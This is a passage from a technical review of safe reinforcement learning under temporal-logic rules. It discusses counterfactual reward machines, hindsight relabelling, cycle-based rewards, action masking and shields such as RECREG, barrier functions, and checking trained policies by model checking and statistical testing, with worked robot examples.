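The robot has learned how to finish a delivery before it has held a parcel. It has also learned, without breaking the rule, that a third step in the heat would break it. One example is useless because a robot in a hot cell is never in h0.

These examples are valid because a reward machine does not alter the environment's dynamics, as *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes. The probability of landing in $s'$ is $P(s,a,s')$ whatever state the reward machine is in, so each invented example occurs with the same probability as a real one would. *Reward Machines* uses this fact to prove that Q-learning with CRM still converges to an optimal policy, provided that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

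The argument fails if the environment state leaves out something tied to the automaton state. If the robot moves more slowly with a parcel and its state does not include the load, a step it took in t0 gives the wrong next position for t1. Adding the load to the state fixes this, but then many of the invented pairs, such as "carrying a parcel, in t0", never occur. CRM also requires an off-policy algorithm, such as Q-learning, which can learn from actions its current policy would not have chosen. This rules out PPO in its standard form.

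In the *Reward Machines* experiments, CRM beat plain learning on the product MDP in every domain. In one, a simulated cheetah-like robot running back and forth between two points completed about nine laps per episode with CRM. CRM helped much less when the robot had to pass five points in a line and earned its reward only at the last. In some runs it reached the end in about 120 steps, but not reliably. The examples CRM invents contain the reward only if the robot physically reaches the last point, and by then it has already passed the other four.

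The extra examples require more computation. The diver rule in Seaquest has 31 states before a violation, so each frame of the game would produce 31 examples. Combining CRM with automated reward shaping helped in the gridworlds but made learning worse in a task with moving balls, where the state is continuous.

### Relabelling failed runs

If a robot never reaches the desk, CRM gives it no delivery reward, whichever automaton state is substituted. Hindsight experience replay (HER) can still use such a run for learning by changing the goal afterwards. If the robot ended at the charger, HER stores a copy of the run as a successful attempt to reach the charger. The network takes the goal as an input, so what it learns about reaching the charger can help it reach the desk.

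*Do It for HER* applies this to the product MDP by making each goal a pair of environment state and automaton state. For the delivery, the true goal is the desk paired with t1, the last state before success, because the automaton here reads a cell's label as the robot leaves the cell. A robot that carries the parcel to the charger produces the goal "charger, t1", which is useful practice for the last stage, while one that arrives without the parcel produces "charger, t0".

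Relabelling works best when the program can read the goal's coordinates, and a plain fact such as *desk* hides them. The paper therefore uses a temporal logic whose facts are first-order formulas, which can contain numbers, variables and quantifiers. A car's checkpoint, for instance, becomes

$$(x+0.2)^2 + (y+0.08)^2 < 0.03^2.$$

At each step, a solver for such formulas serves as the labelling function by deciding which of them hold. The program replaces each formula with a letter and compiles the result into an ordinary finite automaton. This works because the paper excludes formulas that compare a variable's current value with its value at the next step. The designer can therefore express "never speed up" only by adding the previous speed to the state.

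The combined method, CRM-HER, copies each run once for every automaton state and then relabels the copies, which gives $2|Q|$ artificial runs for each real one. The experiments compared it with CRM alone, HER alone and neither, over 20 training runs per task. Only CRM-HER learned the hardest task, in which a car had to pass two checkpoints in either order and then park in a particular spot at the right angle. CRM alone did worse when the final position was hard to reach, and HER alone gave mixed results. With a two-jointed robot arm, no method was best throughout. The paper shows success rates only as curves, so the gains are hard to quantify.

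None of the seven tasks in these experiments contained a safety rule, which can cause a problem for relabelling. The goal for a relabelled run is the last state the agent visited. If the robot steps in a puddle and the episode ends, that state is "puddle, tx", and the program rewards the robot for reaching it. The network then learns to reach the failure sink when given the sink as its goal. This does no harm if the network treats the two goals separately, but neural networks generalize between similar inputs, so the robot might also step in the puddle when its goal is a desk right beside it. Leaving such runs out of the relabelling would avoid the problem. ACQL, which depended heavily on relabelling, learns its safety values with a separate network.

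### Rewarding progress around a cycle

A task that recurs forever, such as patrolling, has no final state to use as a goal. *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (Shah, Voloshin and colleagues, 2024) handles such tasks by looking for cycles in the automaton. Its method, CyclER, changes the reward, despite having "experience replay" in its name. It replaces a reward of 1 for each visit to an accepting state with smaller rewards along the way.

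Before training, a depth-first search lists every path from the initial state to an accepting state and every path from one accepting state to the next, leaving out paths with looping detours. After each run, the program goes back over the steps between two visits to accepting states. For each listed path $c$, it awards $1/|c|$ the first time the agent took each of the path's transitions, where $|c|$ is the number of transitions in the path. It keeps only the rewards from the path with the highest total. The rewards for a completed path add up to 1, and repeating a transition earns nothing extra.

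In the paper's example, an agent must keep visiting a red, a green and a yellow region and never enter a blue one. The automaton has three paths to its accepting state. The table shows the total reward from each path, depending on how far the agent got:

| Path | Red only | Red, then green | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three regions at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| red, then yellow and green at once | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
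| red, then green, then yellow | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| **Reward the agent receives** | **1/2** | **2/3** | **1** |

The regions do not overlap, so only the last path is possible. CyclER has no list of impossible transitions and rules them out only through experience. It has ruled them out once the agent has reached green, but an agent that has reached only red gets its reward from an impossible path. Reaching red therefore earns 1/2, and then reaching green adds only 1/6. The formula allows any order, but all three paths begin with red, so an agent that visits green first gets no credit for it.

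In two of the three test environments, Shah and colleagues also rewarded the agent for approaching the next region, using numerical signals similar to robustness. Without such signals, CyclER has no advantage for a formula such as "eventually stay in the cool room for good", whose automaton has no intermediate transitions to reward.

### The constraint in cycle experience replay

The agent also has an ordinary task reward, and it should earn as much of it as it can while satisfying the formula. Shah and colleagues maximize

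$$\mathcal{R}_\pi + \lambda V_\pi,$$

where $\mathcal{R}_\pi$ is the expected task return and $V_\pi$ the expected return from the formula. The discount in $V_\pi$ applies only at accepting visits, so a slow patrol is worth as much as a fast one. Unlike the Lagrange multiplier in PPO-Lagrangian, $\lambda$ stays fixed during training.

They prove that a large enough $\lambda$ makes the best policy put the formula first. It must exceed $(R_{\max}-R_{\min})/(g(1-\gamma))$, where $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ bound the task reward per step and $g$ is the gap in $V_\pi$ between the best policies and all others. With rewards from 0 to 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a gap of 0.1, $\lambda$ must be above 1,000. The gap is usually unknown and can be zero, so in practice the designer has to try several values. In FlatWorld, a simulated plane with the coloured regions and scattered bonus areas, the results changed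 abruptly:

| $\lambda$ | Accepting visits per run | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0 | 62.7 |
| 200 | 0.0 | 69.6 |
| 300 | 2.0 | 37.2 |
| 400 | 2.1 | 34.3 |

A second theorem shows that maximizing the CyclER reward also nearly maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula, provided there is a bound $M$ on how late an unsuccessful run can still visit an accepting state. With $M = 100$, keeping the error to at most 0.05 requires the formula's discount factor to be at least 0.9995. No such bound exists for a robot with a small risk of slipping into a puddle on every round, because it may patrol correctly for any length of time before it fails.

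The main comparison used FlatWorld and two simulated robot environments, with five random seeds. The baseline, LCER, uses counterfactual replay and a reward only at accepting states:

| Environment | CyclER: visits / task reward | LCER: visits / task reward | LCER without task reward: visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlatWorld | 2.0 / 45.3 | 0.0 / 103.4 | 0.8 |
| ZonesEnv | 1.8 / −27.8 | 0.0 / −3.8 | 0.0 |
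| ButtonsEnv | 2.6 / 30.4 | 0.0 / 118.8 | 0.6 |

LCER learned to collect bonuses instead of satisfying the formula. Removing the task reward helped it only a little, so distraction by bonuses explains only part of its failure. Two rewards based on robustness also produced no accepting visits in the robot environments. CyclER completed the loop about twice per run and still responded to the bonuses. When Shah and colleagues trained it in FlatWorld without the task reward, it made 2.2 visits instead of 2.0 but collected 27.4 in bonuses instead of 45.3. These figures come from the best policies found during training, so they are weak evidence of how reliably training succeeds.

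### Progress along the edge of a hazard

The task reward in ZonesEnv was negative because hazard areas carry a small penalty. The formula required the agent to keep visiting four coloured zones and did not include the hazards. If the hazards were the only source of negative reward, the CyclER agent incurred about seven times as much hazard penalty as the LCER agent. Part of the difference may come from the CyclER agent moving around more, since the LCER agent never finished a loop. But the result fits a weakness of distance to acceptance, which reflects danger only when a dangerous step changes the automaton state.

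The safety filter in mission-driven exploration addresses this only one step at a time. Suppose the shortest route to the shelf passes six cells beside a puddle, and the robot has a 5% chance of slipping into it at each. The filter accepts each step because its risk is within 0.1 of a perfectly safe action's. But the robot ends up in the puddle on $1 - 0.95^6 \approx 26\%$ of these trips, even if a slightly longer route is dry. The filter also covers only places that are forbidden throughout the task, so it cannot apply the hot-zone rule.

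The printed pseudocode makes risky actions look better than they are. It adds up the remaining distance only for simulations that end safely, but divides the total by the number of all simulations. If a safe action leaves 5 units to go in all 20 simulations, its average is 5. If a risky action leaves 5 units in 18 simulations and hits an obstacle in the other two, its average is 4.5, so the program ranks it above the safe action.

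The cheetah-like robot in *Reward Machines* is short-sighted in the same way, even though its task has no hazards. One method trained a separate policy for each automaton transition and rewarded it for reaching that transition as soon as possible. The robot ran at full speed to each turning point, overshot it, and completed about six laps instead of nine. If there had been a puddle just past the turning point, the robot would have run into it. CRM avoided the overshoot because it kept the original reward and learned to slow down before the turn. Biased exploration also keeps the original reward, so with enough training an agent can learn to avoid the puddle, but it may fall in many times first. Wang and colleagues do not report how many violations occurred during training.

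CRM can reduce how many violations an agent needs to learn a rule, but only if the dangerous step is legal in some other automaton state. Waiting in a hot cell is legal in h1, so the robot can learn from doing so what waiting would do in h2. Stepping on wet floor is forbidden both before and after the pickup, so a robot whose episodes end at delivery has to step on it at least once to learn where the puddles are. Random exploration can also break a rule the robot has already learned. If a robot in h2 takes a random action 10% of the time, and two of its five actions keep it in the heat, it breaks the rule on 4% of its visits to h2 even with accurate Q-values, unless something replaces the unsafe action before the robot carries it out.

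## Blocking violations while the policy learns

A program can check each action before the robot carries it out. In the simplest check, action masking, the program works out which label would follow from the policy's proposed action and advances a copy of the safety automaton by that label. If the copy reaches its violating state, the program rejects the action and tries the policy's next choice.

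Quint and colleagues tested masking in Atari games with a DQN, whose Q-values rank all the actions. The rule against moving in the same direction four times in a row depends only on the agent's own moves, so the program always knows the next label. The table gives violations of this rule per 100 steps during evaluation:

| Game | No constraint | Mask in training only | Mask during evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
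| Breakout | 13.59 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 9.74 | 8.30 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 10.88 | 14.62 | 0 |

The agents never broke the rule when the mask was on during evaluation, whether or not they had trained with the mask. When the mask was removed after training, the Breakout agent almost never broke the rule, but the Space Invaders agent broke it more often than an agent that had never had a mask. One likely reason is that the agent is never penalized for proposing a blocked move, so it doesn't learn to stop proposing it.

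The mask's effect on the score depended on the rule. In Seaquest, agents with the mask on throughout averaged 1,927 points and unconstrained agents averaged 2,250, but both averages varied by more than 400 points. A Breakout rule that keeps the paddle close to the ball lowered the average more clearly, from 272 to 218.

### One step is too short

Quint and colleagues point out that their agents always had at least one permitted action, but the delivery robot may reach a state where it has none. Suppose it is in the middle of the wide hot room with the automaton in h1. Every action leads to h2, which the mask allows. One step later, every action leads to h3, so the mask blocks them all.

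Engineers face the same problem in runtime assurance, where a trusted safety controller takes over from an untrusted one when necessary. In *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) explain why a common switching rule is unsafe. The rule simulates the untrusted controller for a fixed time and switches if the simulation enters an unsafe state. By the time it switches, inertia and delays may leave the safety controller unable to prevent the violation. The safety controller should instead take over before the system leaves the recoverable set, the states from which that controller can keep the system safe forever.

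### The shield as a game

Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields to reinforcement learning in 2018. Before training, a classical shield finds the recoverable states by solving a game on the product of the safety automaton and a simplified model of the environment. The agent chooses an action, and an opponent then chooses any outcome the model allows. The agent wins if it avoids the violating state forever.

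Let $W_0$ contain every product state that is not a violation. The program repeatedly removes states from which the agent cannot guarantee staying in the set:

$$W_{k+1} = \{x \in W_k : \text{for some action } a, \text{ every possible successor of } x \text{ is in } W_k\}.$$

The computation stops when a round removes no states. The remaining states form the winning region, and the shield allows only actions whose possible successors all lie in that region.

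For example, take a corridor of seven cells, numbered 0 to 6. Cells 0 and 6 are cool and the five between them are hot. The robot can wait or move one cell left or right, and its moves always succeed. There are 12 product states without a violation. The table shows those in the left half and the middle, and the right half mirrors them.

| State | Result | Allowed actions |
|---|---|---|
| (0, h0) | winning | wait, right |
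| (1, h1) | winning | left, wait |
| (1, h2) | winning | left |
| (2, h1) | winning | left |
| (2, h2) | removed in round 1 | none |
| (3, h2) | removed in round 1 | none |
| (3, h1) | removed in round 2 | none |

In (1, h1), the one-step mask would let the robot move right into (2, h2), where a violation is certain, but the shield blocks this move. The round in which a state drops out is also its distance to violation in environment steps, because the opponent can force a violation within that many steps. State (3, h1) drops out in round 2 and (2, h1) never drops out, but the hop count gives both states a distance of 2.

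If a move can fail and leave the robot where it is, the opponent in the game can make every move fail. The first round then removes all five h2 states, the second removes all five h1 states, and only the two cool cells remain. The shield therefore keeps the robot out of the heat, even if moves fail only once in a million attempts.

This pessimism limits where classical shields are useful. The model needs to include only the dynamics that matter for safety, but it must cover everything that could go wrong. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that the approach is reasonable only for known environments or simple rules.

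### Shields that allow some risk

A probabilistic shield, such as the one Jansen and colleagues published in 2020, replaces the opponent with transition probabilities. It computes the lowest probability of violation achievable after each action and blocks actions that are too risky.

In the corridor, suppose each move fails 1% of the time:

| State and action | Risk of a violation |
|---|---|
| (0, h0), move right | 0.0001 |
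| (1, h1), move left | 0.0001 |
| (1, h1), wait | 0.01 |
| (1, h1), move right | 0.99 |

A threshold of 0.001 allows the robot to step into the first hot cell if it leaves at once. If the move out fails, the robot is in (1, h2), where even the safest action has a risk of 0.01, so no action meets the threshold. The shield then needs a fallback, such as taking the safest action.

Small risks add up, as they do with the filter in mission-driven exploration. A robot that enters the heat 1,000 times, with a 0.0001 risk of breaking the rule each time, has about a 10% chance of breaking it at least once. Computing these risks also requires the transition probabilities, which the agent usually doesn't know when it starts learning.

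### A task policy and a backup policy

RECREG, Goodall and Belardinelli's method, addresses both problems. It trains two policies on the product MDP. The task policy maximizes reward, and the backup policy minimizes the probability of ever breaking the rule. At step $t$, the task policy proposes an action $a$. RECREG estimates the probability of a violation if the agent takes $a$ and then follows the backup policy forever. If this risk is below a limit $\epsilon_t$, the agent takes $a$. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action.

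An earlier method, Recovery RL, also has two policies, but it estimates risk under the combination of both. It can therefore rate an action as dangerous because the task policy tends to take risky actions afterward, even if the backup policy could easily recover. Goodall and Belardinelli argue that this causes unnecessary interventions.

The two methods also treat rejected actions differently in training. In Recovery RL, the task policy learns as if the agent had taken the proposed action, so a dangerous proposal gets credit for whatever the backup policy achieved. RECREG instead gives the rejected action a value of 0. If all rewards are zero or positive, no rejected action can have a higher value than a permitted one. The RECREG paper proves that the task policy's values then converge to the best return available under the restrictions.

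With negative rewards, a value of 0 can instead make a rejected action look better than every permitted one, so the task policy would keep proposing it. This can happen in Media Streaming, one of the paper's test environments, which gives the agent a reward of −1 each time it chooses the faster of two ways to refill a data buffer. The proof does not cover this environment.

### Dividing up the risk

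The designer sets a total risk $\epsilon$, and the limits $\epsilon_t$ must add up to no more than that. For an episode of $T$ steps, each limit can be $\epsilon/T$. For an endless run, Goodall and Belardinelli suggest

$$\epsilon_t = \frac{6\epsilon}{\pi^2 (t+1)^2}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the limit falls from about 0.03 at the first step to 0.000003 at the hundredth, so the task policy can soon take almost no risk.

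Their main safety theorem states that the total probability of a violation stays below $\epsilon$ if the backup policy's risk is below $\epsilon$ at the start. In the proof, $t$ is the last step at which the task policy acted. The risk from then on is less than $\epsilon_t$ because the action passed the test. The risk before that step is at most the sum of the earlier limits, so the total is at most $\sum_t \epsilon_t \le \epsilon$.

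The argument leaves out the risk that the backup policy takes before the task policy first acts. Suppose $\epsilon = 0.05$, spread evenly over 100 steps. The robot starts beside a puddle, and even the backup policy has a 4% chance of slipping into it on the first move. After that the robot is on dry ground, and the task policy can take 99 actions with a risk of almost 0.0005 each. The total risk is about 8.6%, even though the theorem's conditions hold.

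A slightly weaker bound does hold. Let $V_t$ be the backup policy's risk from the state at step $t$, with $V_t = 1$ after a violation. While the backup policy acts, the average of $V_t$ does not change. After a permitted task action, the average of $V_{t+1}$ is below $\epsilon_t$. Each step therefore raises the average by at most $\epsilon_t$, and

$$\Pr(\text{violation}) \le V_0 + \sum_t \epsilon_t.$$

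Under the theorem's conditions this is less than $2\epsilon$. To keep the total below $\epsilon$, the designer can subtract $V_0$ from the budget before dividing it.

Goodall and Belardinelli find an even split of the budget too conservative in practice. They start with the whole budget, subtract only the probability that the current action causes an immediate violation, and divide the result by the probability that it doesn't. For example, if the budget is 0.05 and an action has an immediate risk of 0.01, the agent has $(0.05-0.01)/0.99 \approx 0.04$ left.

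This version can also exceed its risk budget. Suppose the budget is 10%, and an action leads with equal probability to a safe state or to one where the backup policy has a risk just under 20%. The average risk is just under 10%, so the action passes. The action has no immediate risk, so the budget stays at 10%. If the robot lands in the safe state, the task policy can take another action with a risk of almost 10%, which brings the total to about 15%. ProbShield, a related method from 2025, avoids this by dividing the remaining budget among the possible next states. The agent has to choose this division along with each action, which makes learning harder.

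### Which guarantees hold from the first step

RECREG has three modes, which differ in how they obtain the risk:

| Mode | Source of the risk estimate | When the guarantee applies |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | known transition probabilities | from the first step |
| Model-based | a model built from counts of past transitions | after enough visits to every state-action pair |
| Model-free | values learned directly from experience | in the limit of endless learning |

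In the exact mode, the program computes the safest policy and all the risks before training. The agent still has to learn the rewards, but the shield already works.

The other two modes look only $H^*$ steps ahead, on the assumption that if an action is too risky, the risk is already detectable within that horizon. Goodall and Belardinelli say that the largest distance from the automaton's initial state to its violating state is often a good choice for $H^*$. This heuristic fails when the danger lies in the environment. In MiniPacman, a small maze with a ghost, the rule "never touch the ghost" has a two-state automaton and a distance of 1, but Goodall and Belardinelli set $H^*$ to 20.

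To allow for errors in its model, the model-based mode permits an action only if the estimated risk is at most $\epsilon_t - \epsilon'$, where $\epsilon'$ is a safety margin. Its guarantee holds with high probability once the agent has tried every action in every state on the order of

$$\left(\frac{H^*}{\epsilon'}\right)^2 |S| \log\frac{|A||S|}{\delta}$$

times, where $\delta$ is a failure probability. MiniPacman has 8,124 states. With the paper's margin of 0.0005, the first two factors alone come to 13 trillion visits to each pair. For a 9 × 9 grid with a horizon of 2, they still come to 1.3 billion. A worst-case bound like this can be far too pessimistic, but without it nothing guarantees that the estimates are good enough.

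The visits must include the dangerous actions, such as running into the ghost, so no guarantee can cover this early period. The model-free mode has a similar conflict, because its convergence proof requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, while a working shield blocks the dangerous ones.

### Results with and without a known model

Goodall and Belardinelli tested RECREG with ten random seeds in each environment. The returns and safety probabilities below for the two learning modes cover the last 100 training episodes, so they do not show how often the agents broke the rules early in training.

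| Environment (target) | Exact | Model-based | Model-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep a data buffer from emptying (0.96) | −21.4 / 0.951 | −22.9 / 0.985 | −21.7 / 0.961 |
| cross a bridge beside lava (0.95) | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.997 / 0.998 | 0.998 / 0.998 |
| 15 × 15 grid, rule with a ten-step deadline (0.99) | 26.3 / 0.997 | 23.2 / 0.996 | 26.5 / 0.979 |
| MiniPacman (0.99) | 0.995 / 0.997 | 0.063 / 0.984 | 0.912 / 0.894 |

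In MiniPacman, the agent with the known model nearly always collected the food and escaped the ghost. Without that model, the model-free agent broke the rule in about one episode in ten, and the model-based agent came close to the target but almost never got the food. The model-free agent also had no advantage over ordinary constrained learning, since PPO-Lagrangian had almost the same safety probability, 0.891, and a higher return, 0.978.

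Goodall and Belardinelli say that both learning modes consistently reach the desired safety probability, with deviations mainly in larger environments. In their results tables, however, each mode reaches the listed target in five of nine tests. Part of the difference between the claim and the results may come from the target for the 15 × 15 grid, which is 0.99 in the tables but 0.975 in the description of the environment. With 0.975, the model-free mode reaches the target in eight tests and the model-based mode in six.

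The exact mode's result for the data buffer is slightly below its target, by no more than the standard error. In all four environments in the table, the exact mode earned higher returns than ProbShield, which is also given the transition probabilities. On the 15 × 15 grid, for instance, ProbShield's return was 19.0. But ProbShield trained a neural policy with PPO while RECREG used tabular Q-learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the shields.

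### Seaquest with a learned model

For larger problems, the method builds on DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a neural model of the environment and trains policies inside it. Before each action, the program simulates 512 short futures in which the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the backup policy. If more than 1% of them contain a violation, the backup policy takes over.

In Seaquest, the first test used the 30-step diver rule, and the simulations looked 50 steps ahead, far enough to see the deadline pass. The results are averages over five seeds:

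| Method | Return | Violation rate (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, no constraint | 2,440 | 17.9 |
| DreamerV3 with a Lagrangian penalty | 580 | 1.9 |
| earlier shield with a learned model (AMBS) | 2,480 | 2.0 |
| RECREG | 2,700 | 2.5 |

RECREG reduced violations by a factor of about seven without lowering the return, while the penalty reduced them but also eliminated most of the return. The differences between RECREG and the earlier shield are smaller than the standard errors. A second rule required the submarine to surface only with a diver, keep enough oxygen and avoid enemies. With that rule, RECREG earned 3,140, compared with 2,440 for the unconstrained agent, and had slightly fewer violations. Following this rule also helps the agent score, so safety and reward hardly conflict.

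The safety theorem gives no useful bound for these runs. An episode can last 27,000 steps, so a limit of 1% per step adds up to a bound of 270 on a probability, which can't exceed 1.

### Barrier functions for continuous control

A robot that can choose any speed and steering angle has no short list of actions to check. Li and Belta (2019), in *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Control Barrier Functions*, correct the action instead of rejecting it. A control barrier function $h(s)$ is zero or positive wherever the robot is safe, and the robot may only take actions that satisfy

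$$\dot h(s) + \alpha\, h(s) \ge 0,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Suppose $h$ is the distance to wet floor and $\alpha$ is 0.5 per second. At a distance of 1 m, the robot may approach at up to 0.5 m/s. At 10 cm, it may approach at only 5 cm/s. It has to slow down as it gets closer and never arrives.

The barrier functions depend on the automaton's current state. The program derives a safety condition from that state, as ACQL later did, and turns each part of the condition into a barrier function. In Li and Belta's running example, the agent must visit region $c$ before it visits $a$ or $b$. Two barrier functions keep the agent out of $a$ and $b$ until it has visited $c$, after which neither applies.

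At each step, the software solves a quadratic program, an optimization problem that computers can solve quickly, to find the smallest correction to the policy's action that satisfies all the barrier conditions. The correction also pulls the action towards the nearest region that would advance the automaton, but the software weakens this pull when it conflicts with a barrier.

If a safety condition contains an "or", the method as printed uses the alternative with the lowest robustness. This is stricter than necessary, because using the alternative with the highest robustness would be enough. For example, a robot that must either avoid the corridor or carry a permit is already safe if it has the permit, but the method could still force it out of the corridor.

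The experiment simulated a wheeled robot in a channel with three goals and two moving obstacles. The robot had to visit goal 1 or 2 and then goal 3, and stay in the channel until it had done so. With the barrier functions on, it never left the channel during training. Without them, it learned to stay inside only gradually, through a penalty. The pull towards the next goal sped up early learning, but when the nearest goal lay outside the channel, it could leave a controller without a learned policy stuck at the border. The trained policy went to the other goal instead.

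In 20 evaluation trials with the barriers on, agents trained with barriers succeeded more often than agents trained without them. Those trained without barriers had learned to get around obstacles by leaving the channel, which the barriers then prevented. The barriers did not protect the robot from the obstacles, whose movements the program could not predict. During training, robots with barriers even came closer to the obstacles, because they had less room to evade them.

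When a rule counts steps, barrier functions selected this way account only for the next label, as ACQL's safety conditions do. For the hot-zone rule, the barrier appears only in h2, by which time a robot in the middle of the hot room is already outside the safe region. This problem could not occur in the channel experiment because the walls stayed in place until the robot reached goal 3.

The safety filter of So and colleagues can detect such dangers earlier because its value function accounts for the whole temporal-logic formula. Other recent shields for continuous control learn the robot's dynamics from data, while Li and Belta's method requires the designer to supply them as equations.

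### What a shield costs

A shield can block safe actions, partly because it allows an action only if the backup policy could keep the system safe afterwards. If a robot's backup policy can only brake, the shield must stop the robot from driving quickly towards a puddle, even if the robot could easily steer around it. Miller and colleagues note that switching to the backup policy at the edge of the recoverable set is safe but can rule out harmless uses of the untrusted controller.

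The loss of reward can be large compared with the gain in safety. In a harder version of the bridge task, Q-learning without a shield stayed out of the lava in 98.6% of episodes and had a return of 0.986. RECREG's model-free mode raised the safety rate to 99.5%, but its return fell to 0.665 and varied widely between seeds. In three Safety Gym tasks, RECREG's deep version reduced the violation rate by about 90% or more, but its return was 22% to 62% lower than the unconstrained agent's.

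The computing cost depends mainly on how the program obtains the risks. The table gives the number of environment steps per second:

| Environment | Exact or model-free | Model-based, exact calculation | Model-based, 10,000 simulated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| data buffer, 20 states | 2,600 | 1,300 | 90 |
| 15 × 15 grid with a deadline | 2,000 | 525 | 60 |
| MiniPacman, 8,124 states | 2,600 | 250 | 27 |

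The model-free mode only looks up a number, so it runs about as fast as ordinary Q-learning. The exact mode is just as fast during training, not counting the calculation it does beforehand. In Seaquest, simulating futures roughly doubled the training time.

Miller and colleagues also point out that the shield has to stay in place after training, and that adding one to a trained policy may leave it with less than the best achievable reward. Their method instead builds safety into the reward. They prove that the best policy under the modified reward is safe, and optimal for the original reward, if its value is at least zero. The method needs no model and no shield at deployment, but the proof covers only the best policy. A learner that has not yet found that policy can still enter unsafe states, so training should be done in a simulator.

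## Checking the policy after training

Three claims about the safety of a trained policy are easy to confuse, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The algorithm converges to a safe policy | a proof, and training that meets its assumptions |
| This trained network is safe | a calculation, test or certificate for this network |
| This network is safe with its shield | the same for the network and shield together |

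ACQL's convergence theorem applies to the algorithm and does not cover a network whose training stopped after 5 million steps. Results for a shielded system don't apply to the network alone either. The Space Invaders agent trained with an action mask followed its rule only while the mask was on.

### Calculating the probability of a violation

After training, the policy stops changing. Together with the product MDP it then forms a Markov chain, in which each state has fixed probabilities for the next state. A model checker, a program that verifies properties of such systems, can calculate the probability $x$ of ever reaching a violating state:

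$$x(s,q) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s,q) \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\; x\big(s', \delta(q,L(s'))\big).$$

The exceptions are violating states, where $x$ is 1, and states that cannot lead to a violation, where it is 0. The least achievable probability of violation assumes the best action in each state, while $x$ averages over the actions this policy takes.

Suppose the delivery robot has to cross a strip of two hot cells, numbered 1 and 2, between the cool cells 0 and 3. Its policy is to always move right, and each move has a 10% chance of failing, which leaves the robot where it is.

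| State | Violation probability | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| (2, h2) | 0.1 | the move out may fail |
| (1, h2) | 1 | the next cell is hot whether or not the move succeeds |
| (1, h1) | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19 | average over the two states above |
| (0, h0) | 0.19 | the robot enters cell 1 sooner or later |

Over ten crossings, the probability of a violation is $1 - 0.81^{10} \approx 88\%$. If the robot crosses the strip forever, the probability is 1, even if the chance of a violation on each crossing is only one in a million. A designer therefore has to decide what period the safety probability should cover.

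To check a shielded network, the model checker treats the network, shield and backup policy as a single policy. Suppose the shield blocks any action with a risk above 5%, where the risk is calculated as if the backup policy takes over after that action. The shield lets the robot enter cell 1, because the backup policy can step back out and the risk is below 1%. The next move to the right has a risk of 10%, so the shield blocks it and the backup policy returns the robot to cell 0, where it tries again. Each visit to cell 1 carries a risk of about 1%. After 300 visits, the probability that the robot has broken the rule is about 95%, and it has never crossed the strip, although every action passed the shield's test or came from the backup policy. A limit that shrinks over time, as in RECREG, prevents this, but the model checker then has to include the time step in the state.

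Goodall and Belardinelli note that the calculation takes time polynomial in the number of product states. For their 15 × 15 grid with the ten-step deadline, a program could run a neural policy once for each of the 4,950 product states and then solve a system of 4,950 linear equations. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Six joint angles with 100 possible values each give a trillion states.

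*Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Gu, 2024) describes this problem in a tool that plans routes for self-driving cars. The tool searches every state of a driving scenario for actions that avoid collisions and keep the car on the road. The search is sound and complete, so any plan it returns is correct, and it finds one if one exists. A reinforcement learner can then look for the fastest of the safe plans, though learning alone would be neither sound nor complete. The search time grows exponentially with the length of the scenario. Systems that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion are even harder to check, because no algorithm can decide in general whether they reach a given state.

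These guarantees also apply only to the model. In the tool's first version, the car could turn at only two angular speeds, unlike a real car.

### What 300 clean episodes show

If a model checker cannot handle the system, testers can run the policy and count violations. Suppose it completes 300 independent episodes without one. If its true violation rate were $p$, the probability of this result would be $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

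$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. They would need 2,995 episodes without a violation to claim a rate below 0.1%, and about 30,000 to claim one below 0.01%. A single violation in the 300 episodes would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. The robot arm trained with ACQL succeeded in all 16 of its simulated test runs, which only supports a failure rate below 17%.

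Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far an average of samples can differ from the true value. It works for any number of violations but gives a weaker result. With 95% confidence, the true violation rate is within 7.8 percentage points of the rate measured over 300 episodes.

The bound covers only the conditions of the test. If each episode lasted 100 steps, it applies only to the first 100 steps. If the risk per step is constant, a 1% violation rate over 100 steps becomes 9.6% over 1,000. The calculation also assumes that nobody used the test results to choose the policy. If 20 saved versions of a network all have a true violation rate of 1%, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them completes 300 episodes without a violation. Whoever picks that version has to test it again on new episodes.

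Testing is harder when no finite run can settle whether the policy meets its goal. If a patrol robot must keep returning to its charger forever, testers need to know how long a run must be to show its long-term behaviour. To set this length, Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) define an $\varepsilon$-recurrence time $T$ in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*. With probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, a run of $T$ steps visits each state in some inescapable group of states twice. The tester then checks whether the automaton accepts a run that stays in this group. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, 738 runs of length $T$ are enough to estimate the policy's probability of meeting its goal to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

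### Distances that serve as proofs

In program verification, "progress measure" has a stricter meaning than in reinforcement learning. Nils Klarlund, who developed the idea around 1990, used the term for a value that is assigned to each program state and must change in a prescribed way at every step. If every step meets this condition, a run of any length satisfies the specification.

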